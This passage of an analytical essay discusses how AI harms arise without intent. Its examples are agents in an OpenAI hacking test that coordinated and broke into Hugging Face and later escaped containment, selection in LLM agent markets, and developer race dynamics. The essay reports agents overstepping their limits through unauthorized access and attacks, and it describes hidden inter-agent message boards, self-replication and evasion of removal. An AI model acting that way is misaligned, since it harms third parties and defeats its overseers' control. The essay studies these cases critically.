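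Others would treat such talk as shorthand. On this view, "the agents decided to attack" means only that training had made certain steps likely in certain circumstances. Chess players say that a program "wants" to protect its queen, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that thinking of it this way is often the best way to predict its next move, whatever is going on inside. A language model has learned from human writing, including writing by people struggling with their consciences, so it may write "we should not" without anything like a conscience affecting what it does. The agents' aims were also unstable. One dropped its objection because an unknown agent had typed "GO", and others abandoned their own tasks to serve what they called the swarm.

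The sceptics also worry that blaming the agents may excuse the company. The security expert Marcus Hutchins explains in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law generally requires an offender to have acted knowingly. OpenAI did not know about the break-in, and nobody can prosecute the agents that wrote about it. The law on price-fixing has a similar gap, because customers can overpay even when nobody has made an agreement.

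The instability is a weaker objection than it looks, since people also drop their scruples when someone who seems to have authority tells them to go ahead. The point about learned language is stronger, but it mostly concerns whether the agents have experiences or deserve blame, and something can be an actor without either. The agents count as actors because they chose their own steps towards a goal, and they intended the break-in as a means to it. Someone who prefers the shorthand reading can describe the same events as an outcome that no one intended.

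Dangerous outcomes can happen even if nobody wants them, whether "nobody" refers to people or machines. No one at OpenAI wanted this break-in, but OpenAI's decisions helped cause it. The agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they had wishes. If they had intentions, they meant to pass a test, and that was enough to start an attack.

The case is also relevant to Heylighen's dispute with writers such as Bostrom and Omohundro. The agents gathered credentials and access because these might be useful later, roughly as Bostrom and Omohundro would predict, and they did so without listing every possible obstacle. Heylighen expects the human values in a model's training text to guide it. Those values appeared in the agents' reasoning and stopped a few of them, but most continued. The case provides little evidence of how far such agents would go. The METR team's terms excluded whether they would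 have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### The people who could have stopped it

OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time. Some of its staff had already seen agents doing much of what led to the attack on Hugging Face, though the company did not foresee the attack itself. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

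A week later, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and knocked it out. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents escaped again the next day. The leaders in charge of the July response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. They treated the episode as an ordinary security fault, which looks like another case of the habit that Merton described. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice or act on several warning signs.

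There may have been another warning outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found AI agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. This inference is reasonable, but it does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

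Several earlier decisions made the break-in possible, and each had a sensible purpose. OpenAI trained the research model to persist because difficult work needs persistence, and to collaborate because teams of agents work faster. It gave some agents very large budgets to measure the most they could do. It also had a system that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company improved the system afterwards with this incident in mind. In a later test, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup it uses for ChatGPT.

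The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are harder to defend, because by then the agents had shown what they would do. In the ChatGPT case, people with doubts about the update had at least discussed it before its release with those who had the power to act. Here, the team that saw the messages in May and the leaders who rebuilt the service in July worked for the same company but did not share the same understanding of the situation. Pinker relies on testing AI systems before they are used, but these agents caused harm while they were being tested.

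The agents could also have held back or raised the alarm, and they knew more about the attack than anyone. Of the four premises that the "nobody wants it" argument needs, they came closest to meeting the first, foresight. They did not meet the third, because neither their task nor their training gave them enough reason to stop.

OpenAI did not end the break-in either. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. They then turned to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, they set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test and later pause some of its training.

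## Selection in markets, from Alchian's firms to a market of language models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a passing score. A harmful trait can also spread through a population in which nobody pursues it, as long as members with the trait last longer or leave more copies than the rest. This process is called selection, and economists were describing it in markets decades before anyone could test it on language models.

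### Travellers leaving Chicago

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a market can end up with efficient firms even if no firm knows how to be efficient. He thought the textbook assumption that firms choose whatever brings the highest profit was no guide to action, because each decision has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. He had met this problem at RAND, a research organisation that mainly served the US Air Force. Levallois's *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008) describes how Alchian tested the usual formula for predicting the labour needed to build an aircraft and found an average error of 25 percent.

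A firm that can't work out the best decision may still make a good one by chance. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might think their drivers had planned well. If the petrol supply moves to another road, some of the stranded drivers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing the drivers' plans.

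In a market, firms that make a profit stay in business and firms that keep losing money close, whatever the people running them intended. A firm can survive without making the highest possible profit, since it only has to do better than its actual competitors.

Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that they have not changed the size of their workforce. They may all be telling the truth, but firms that already used more machines and fewer workers now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. A researcher who relied on the employers' answers would have predicted no change, which is a problem for anyone who infers what will happen from what people want.

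Firms may also survive by luck, so a firm's long life is weak evidence that its owners knew what they were doing. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

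Alchian thought that real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting at random. Because they copy imperfectly, some of them innovate by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. Vaid's agents imitated success in much the same way when they copied cheats that had worked for their teammates.

### What a firm passes on

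The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 to using biology as a model for firms. According to Levallois, she thought Alchian's approach gave up the study of firms' purposes, which economists then regarded as essential. She and later critics also asked what a firm has in place of genes. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He had added the analogy because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help.

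The reply is fair in that the petrol example needs no biology, but the example does need drivers who stay on their roads. If they kept switching at random, the location of the petrol would not separate lucky drivers from unlucky ones. So anyone who predicts lasting change has to identify something that lasts. Purposes matter too, because a driver with a purpose might pay someone to move the petrol, much as firms lobby to change the law.

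In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that routines play the role of genes in firms. A firm's routines are its settled ways of hiring, setting prices, making things and deciding what research to pay for. They last because staff keep following them as the way the firm does things. A firm copies its routines when it opens a new branch, and competitors try to copy them too. Firms also vary their routines, especially when they are doing badly and look for something better. Profitable firms grow, so more of the industry comes to follow their routines.

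People who copy a routine may not know which part of it made the money. A shop that copies a successful competitor's sales script will probably copy any misleading sentences in it too.

### How selection on one trait moves another

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced selection to three conditions in 1970. The members of a population must vary, new members must resemble the ones they came from (inheritance), and the differences must affect how long members survive or how many copies they leave. These conditions don't require genes, or that any member want to survive.

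Selection on one trait can change others that tend to go with it. Suppose that half the bicycle repair shops in a city test every bicycle before returning it, and the other half don't. The careful shops fix 90 percent of faults and the hasty ones fix 50 percent. Testing takes time, so careful shops charge more, and customers compare only prices. As a result, each hasty shop leaves, say, an average of 1.5 successors that work the same way, while each careful shop leaves 0.5.

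| Generation | Share of hasty shops | Average share of faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 54% |
| 3 | 96% | 51% |

Customers favoured cheap shops, which in this city were the hasty ones, so repairs could get worse overall without any shop getting worse at them or any customer asking for worse work.

The general rule is the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives before applying similar methods to AI:

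change in a trait's average = covariance of relative fitness with the trait + average change in copying

Relative fitness is the number of successors a member leaves, divided by the average number. The covariance is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. In the first generation of shops it is ½ × (0.5 − 1) × (0.9 − 0.7) + ½ × (1.5 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.7), or −0.10, which is the average's fall from 70 to 60 percent. The last term is zero here because new shops copy old ones exactly. If copying tends to change a trait in one direction, the average will move that way even without selection.

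The equation doesn't distinguish a trait that helps its owner survive from one that merely accompanies such a trait. Biologists call traits that vary together correlated traits.

### Twenty agents and two payment rules

In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using language models that did arithmetic for pay. Each market had 20 agents and ran for 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents answered the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

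All the agents ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their instructions, or system prompts. The researchers made the first 20 prompts by having the model rewrite one short original "with variation". The original told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number.

An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers then varied the rules:

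- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 and writing cost nothing.
- In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost 1. A token is a word or piece of a word.
- In the neutral condition there was no money, and the program removed two agents at random each round.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked a parent from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, had the model rewrite the parent's prompt, and started the new agent with 1,000 units. In the neutral condition, the program picked the parent at random from the whole population. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

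The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and received no information about the payment rule, their results or the possibility of bankruptcy. The model that rewrote the prompts had no more information than the agents did.

| Condition | Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
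| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the token market, agents came to write about half as much, and nine answers in ten were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues had put a price only on length, but the model does long multiplication much better when it writes out its working. They had also switched off the feature that lets it reason at length before answering. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model, not the markets.

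The surviving prompts show how the change happened. By the last rounds of the accuracy market, prompts instructed agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. In the token market, no prompt instructed agents to give wrong answers, but one began "You are a silent calculator" and another included the rule "Silence is mandatory".

The neutral condition matters because the rewriting model might have its own bias, which the last term of the Price equation measures. Accuracy rose by 29 points there without any selection. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but the model may well tend to add advice about being careful whenever it rewrites a prompt. If so, some of the accuracy market's improvement came from rewriting. That market gained 57 points in total but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. The token market ended 57 points below the neutral condition,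 so its collapse went against whatever bias there was. The rise in token use in the accuracy market was not clearly different from the neutral result, and the researchers don't attribute it to selection.

The neutral condition also supports Borel's point about luck. Although the program removed agents blindly, on average only 6.7 of the 20 original lines of descent were left at the end. In the token market an average of 1.3 were left, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from one founder.

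### The arithmetic of survival

In the token market, an agent that writes *t* tokens per answer has a balance of 1,000 + *n* × (100 − *t*) after *n* rounds, so one can easily calculate from the rules how long it would last.

| Tokens per answer | Change in balance per round | Goes bankrupt in |
|---|---|---|
| 443 | −343 | Round 3 |
| 310 | −210 | Round 5 |
| 160 | −60 | Round 17 |
| 100 or fewer | 0 or more | Never |

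A typical agent from the first round, which uses 310 tokens, has 160 units left after four rounds and is 50 in debt after the fifth. An agent that uses 160 tokens still has 40 units after sixteen rounds and goes bankrupt in the seventeenth. It therefore has many more rounds to become a parent, and because it loses less per round, it is also more likely to be among the five agents from which the program chooses. An agent as thorough as those in the final population of the accuracy market would go bankrupt in the third round.

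Even at the end of the token market, the average agent was losing 60 units a round. Alchian pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf, and agents in this market could likewise succeed by losing money more slowly than the others.

In the accuracy market, a right answer adds 100 and a wrong one takes away 400, so an agent has to be right four times in five to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37 percent, an agent loses an average of 215 a round, almost the same as a typical agent in the token market. The two populations began under nearly equal pressure but moved in opposite directions because the markets rewarded different things. At 94 percent accuracy, an agent gains an average of 70 a round, which helps explain why the accuracy market had only 0.74 bankruptcies a round, compared with 1.99 in the token market.

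Pilgrim and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of the fine on mistakes needed to favor accurate agents in a market that also charges for tokens, although they did not run such a market. The accurate agents wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the terse ones and made 84 fewer mistakes per hundred answers. If each mistake carries a fine equal to the price of *F* tokens, accuracy saves 0.84*F* a round, which exceeds the cost of the extra tokens once *F* is above 283/0.84, or about 337. Selection might settle on agents somewhere between the two types, but a large enough fine should stop the collapse.

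### No agent sought the wrong answers

The agents in this case barely count as actors, because each answered one problem at a time and had no say in its own instructions. None wrote less in order to survive, and none planned to give bad answers, so laboratory staff who tested them one by one for bad intentions would have passed them all.

But people wrote the payment rule. The researchers chose arithmetic because they knew that models do worse at it without written working, so the result can't have surprised them much. Suppose a company instead adopted the same rule to save money. The wrong answers would be a foreseen side effect if its engineers knew about the link between length and accuracy, and an unanticipated consequence if they didn't. Either way, the company could stop the decline on its own by changing what it paid for, as long as someone was checking the answers.

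That condition is easy to meet for arithmetic, since no sensible customer would pay the same for right and wrong answers. It is harder to meet for legal advice or a summary of a long report, where checking the work may take as much effort as redoing it. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields nobody verifies the output.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task. In a pilot, the researchers adjusted several settings, including problem difficulty, so that accuracy could rise or fall. The agents didn't trade or compete for customers. The results show that selection can spread a harmful trait through language-model agents without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often this happens in real businesses.

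### Hendrycks's case that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the larger claim that selection will make AI dangerous to humanity. He starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and argues that AI will meet them. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ because companies and armies want them for different jobs. Developers build new agents from old ones, or at least reuse the designs and data that worked. People will also copy some agents more than others. Selection will therefore act on AI, and it could act fast because computers can produce new generations quickly.

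Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also profit from breaking the law undetected. Or suppose two agents are equally useful, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so involved in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient. The second will probably stay in use longer. Firms that refuse to use such agents fall behind competitors that use them.

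Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI system that takes a person's job. He expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish, and thinks people could lose control of their future as a result.

People will do much of the selecting, but Hendrycks doesn't find this reassuring. Developers under pressure from competitors choose what keeps them in business, which may not be what they would choose if they were free to put safety first. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing the artificial selection practised by breeders from natural selection.

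Lewontin's conditions do lead to selection, but this establishes little about danger. Hendrycks's own examples of things that meet the conditions include car designs, languages and musical genres, which few people fear. His argument depends mostly on the claim that selfish agents will leave more copies. He defines selfishness broadly, which makes the claim easier to defend but less alarming, since an agent can be "selfish" by being cheap and good at somebody's job. An agent that resists shutdown or gathers power is a much greater threat, but Hendrycks concedes in an appendix that such behaviour can sometimes reduce an agent's chances of spreading.

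### Breeding, as with dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders selected many kinds of dog for being gentle and obedient, and often killed those that bit people, so aggression reduced a dog's chances of leaving offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that it matters who controls reproduction. Wild animals reproduce without supervision, so selection favors whatever traits help them do it, whereas people decide when domesticated animals breed. Language models are like domesticated animals in this respect, because their developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

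Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves developers no choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some risky technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid the ones that crash, and regulators punish lapses. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that competing suppliers would neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it has many more uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works.

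Boudry and Friederich's distinction exposes a gap in Hendrycks's argument. But as they point out, "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because people have also bred dogs to fight. In the token market, people controlled reproduction completely, through a program that applied their rule, and the population still became useless. Breeders get what they select for along with whatever is correlated with it. Boudry and Friederich note that potato breeders, for example, sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes.

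However, the experiment does not support the idea that selection by people produces a drive for power. The terse agents were cheap and usually wrong, and nothing suggests they would have objected to being removed. Pilgrim and colleagues compare them to Hendrycks's selfish agents, which is correct under his broad definition of selfishness but would be misleading under the everyday one.

### When would human control fail?

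In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels accepted that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution, but argued that AI research was moving from the first towards the second. Boudry quotes their paper at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and disputes most of it.

One of their examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the program saves promising versions for further rewriting. Boudry answers that these agents multiply only if they do well on tests that people chose. He contrasts the system with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no goal set by anyone. Parasites and deception soon appeared in Tierra, though only inside a sealed computer environment.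 The authors agree on what uncontrolled selection can do but disagree about how near it is.

The strongest argument against the comparison with dogs is that selecting for one trait can also strengthen another, although Müller and his co-authors don't put it that way. Farmers breed cattle for milk, which doesn't help the cattle escape. Developers select AI for the ability to solve problems, which may also help a system get round the people in charge of it. Boudry objects that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, whereas the persistence and teamwork that made OpenAI's agents useful also helped in the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers can measure whether control generally gets harder as ability increases, and the answer may differ between kinds of system.

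Boudry cites some supporting evidence from the writer Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they act as their developers want, and that competition has pushed companies to improve their methods. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that such tests examine only behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to find. Suppose a model does something terrible once in 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but at a million uses a day it would happen about ten times a day. Boudry replies in a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that dog breeders managed for thousands of years by looking only at behaviour and appearance. They did, but a breeder's mistake produced one vicious litter, while a company may have the same model running in millions of conversations.

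Tests can also select for the wrong thing. In Harris's mathematical model, AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones get computing power. If an AI can get extra computing power by deceiving the people who judge it, on top of what it gets for being capable, then selection increases both capability and deception. This result follows from the model's assumptions and doesn't show that real systems gain anything by deceiving. Harris suggests using objective criteria instead of human judgement to reduce this risk. But the criteria also have to measure what people want, and a count of tokens, as in the token market, can fail to do that even though it is objective.

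Müller and colleagues say that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but think the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They add that imperfect attempts to wipe out such systems would leave the ones best at evading removal, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

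Boudry agrees about this danger, and expects AI systems to escape human control and multiply at some point, through accident or malice. He doubts that this would end the world. He argues that computer viruses and the people who fight them have kept pace with each other for decades, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes one exception, early humans, who drove several species of large animal to extinction. This exception is uncomfortable because the humans were much more intelligent than the animals. Boudry answers that escaped AI would have to compete with obedient AI as well as with people.

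They disagree less about policy than one would expect from their argument. Müller and colleagues want regulation now, on the principle that people shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm is irreversible. Boudry thinks this principle ignores the harm of going without a useful technology, and he blames the principle for needless deaths when governments suspended a COVID vaccine. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

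Such a ban would need a way to recognise when a system has begun to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties: agents that create new agents on their own, instructions or memories that pass from one agent to the next, a means of changing them, a pressure that favours some versions, and access to outside systems. They would also require developers to record which version came from which. The token market had three of these properties, since prompts were inherited and rewritten, and the payment rule favoured some over others. It lacked the other two, because its agents could not copy themselves and their only tool was for submitting answers. The agents still filled the market with wrong answers, though the researchers could have shut down every agent by stopping one program.

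## Competition among AI developers

Many of the people involved in the competition among the leading AI companies think it is dangerous, but nobody can end it by stopping one program, as the researchers who ran the token market could have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the competing companies, lists losing control of AI systems among the risks and warns that a commercial race to the bottom can make those risks worse. If the race ended in disaster, that would be a foreseen side effect, at least for those who had thought it likely and carried on.

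### Two companies and four numbers

In a hypothetical case, two companies are each about to release a powerful new model. Each can be careful and spend months testing, or be fast. The payoffs below are invented and already account for the risk of disaster.

| | Second company careful | Second company fast |
|---|---|---|
| First company careful | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 4 |
| First company fast | First gets 4, second gets 0 | 1 each |

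Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to go fast or be careful. If the second company is careful, the first gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the second goes fast, the first gets 1 point by going fast and 0 by being careful. The first company therefore gets one more point by going fast, whatever the second does. The second company can reason the same way, so both go fast and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misunderstood anything, and both would prefer the outcome in which both are careful. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains a point by going fast.

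Now suppose a lone fast company gets only 2, perhaps because it has to pay for the damage its model does. Against a careful rival, being careful now pays 3 and going fast pays 2. Against a fast rival, going fast is still better. The choice therefore depends on what each company expects. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, then:

payoff from being careful = 3*p*

payoff from going fast = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

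A company does better by being careful when *p*, the probability that the other company is careful, is above one half. An inspector who can show each company that the other is doing its tests would push *p* towards 1, and then neither would want to break the arrangement. Trust and verification are enough in this version, but in the original version someone would also have to punish cheating.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to a part of this game. One is trust, which is *p*. The others are a larger shared gain from caution, a smaller gain from cheating, a smaller loss for a careful company whose rival cheats, and a worse result when everyone cheats. For example, if a careful company whose rival cheats receives 0.5 instead of 0, *p* only has to be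 above one third.

Repeated competition can also encourage caution, because companies release one model after another and each can threaten to speed up if the other does. With the original payoffs, if one lapse permanently ends caution, staying careful is worth more than speeding up as long as a company gives the next round at least a third of the weight of the current one. The threat works only if there is a next round. Sellers use the same kind of threat to keep prices high, which harms customers. Among AI developers it could protect the public, though a formal agreement between rivals to slow down could raise questions under competition law.

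### A race with a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins permanently. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can win by taking few precautions when μ is low.

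Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

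*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. More hostility makes it more dangerous because losing hurts more.

When two teams are fully hostile and μ is 1, each chooses a safety level of one half. Each then has a one in two chance of winning and, if it wins, a one in two chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. That payoff would have been twice as high, 0.5, if both had chosen complete safety, so both teams end up worse off, much like the two companies that both go fast.

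Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win unless it cuts its precautions, and stronger teams take this into account when choosing theirs. If all capabilities are public, the best team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. The winner is therefore very dangerous when the top two teams are nearly equal in skill. When hostility between teams is moderate,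 though, making all capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

More teams can also lower the risk. When skill matters a great deal (μ = 5), hostility is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

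Askell and colleagues question whether AI companies are racing toward a finish line. The companies may be competing to stay ahead indefinitely, in which case one with a large lead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Being first may also bring little advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies also have a reason to make their products safe, because customers, courts and regulators punish dangerous ones. But Askell and her colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a model is, and a model may hurt people who never bought it.

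Another weak point is the scoring rule, which assumes that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* suggested that an AI may need to be safe to some degree to work at all. ChatGPT's flattery is a small example, since it made the product worse and OpenAI lost little by removing it. The same reader noted that the model has no regulator. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge several other simplifications, including equal hostility among all the teams. The model's percentages are not useful as forecasts. Its most reliable finding is about hostility, because greater hostility never lowers the risk in any version of the model, whereas more teams or more information can raise or lower it.

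### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The companies' own policies contain some evidence of competitive pressure. In 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic abandoned that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

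Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and reports its claim that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

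This is the position of the careful company that gets 0 in the two-company game, except that Anthropic thinks the public also loses, because a careful developer that falls behind has less influence. Anthropic may be right, but any company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause alone.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up when it changed its policy in 2026. It may have only made explicit an exception that always applied when rivals weren't delaying their models, or competition may have changed what it was willing to promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one participant quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay a model "if needed", and thought it would be strange if this had meant "unless others are not delaying".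 But the same description discussed escape clauses and expected the commitments to work mainly by leading to government policy.

### OpenAI slows down alone

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its model development, which Anthropic had declined to promise to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

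OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for about two weeks, then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also required new monitoring when training its most capable models, which uses roughly 20 percent more computing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

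OpenAI added precautions while it was behind Anthropic in revenue, although a simple account of competition would predict that the company that is behind cuts them. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI had $6.7 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Yicai also described doubts among people online, who said that outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met its own safety requirements and that a laboratory could use a "safety pause" to explain a training run that had gone badly.

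The pause delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. By 11 September Astra was available, and so many subscribers were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). That week Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other laboratories, but that rivals might refuse.

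Amodei published his call to slow down the next day. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed. The agreement is welcome, but it is weak evidence that the companies will slow down. Both companies in the first game would also say they wanted everyone to be careful, since they prefer the payoff of 3 when both are careful to the payoff of 1 when both go fast, and then both would go fast.

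A second pause came after one of OpenAI's research models escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new rules that require a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company also wants a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, for each major training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

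### Do people who foresee harm stop?

OpenAI's pauses show that, despite competition, a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, at some disadvantage to itself, when it thinks its work has become too dangerous. The two-company game lets each company choose only "careful" or "fast", but real companies can choose something in between, as OpenAI did.

But both pauses came after a model had escaped. OpenAI had known for years that capable models might misbehave, yet it did not monitor the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The pauses were also short. They show that OpenAI will stop some of its training for a couple of weeks, but not whether it would stop for a year or give up a product that a rival was about to launch. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because another break-in would have been expensive for the company. A developer has less incentive to stop when most of the harm would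 fall on other people.

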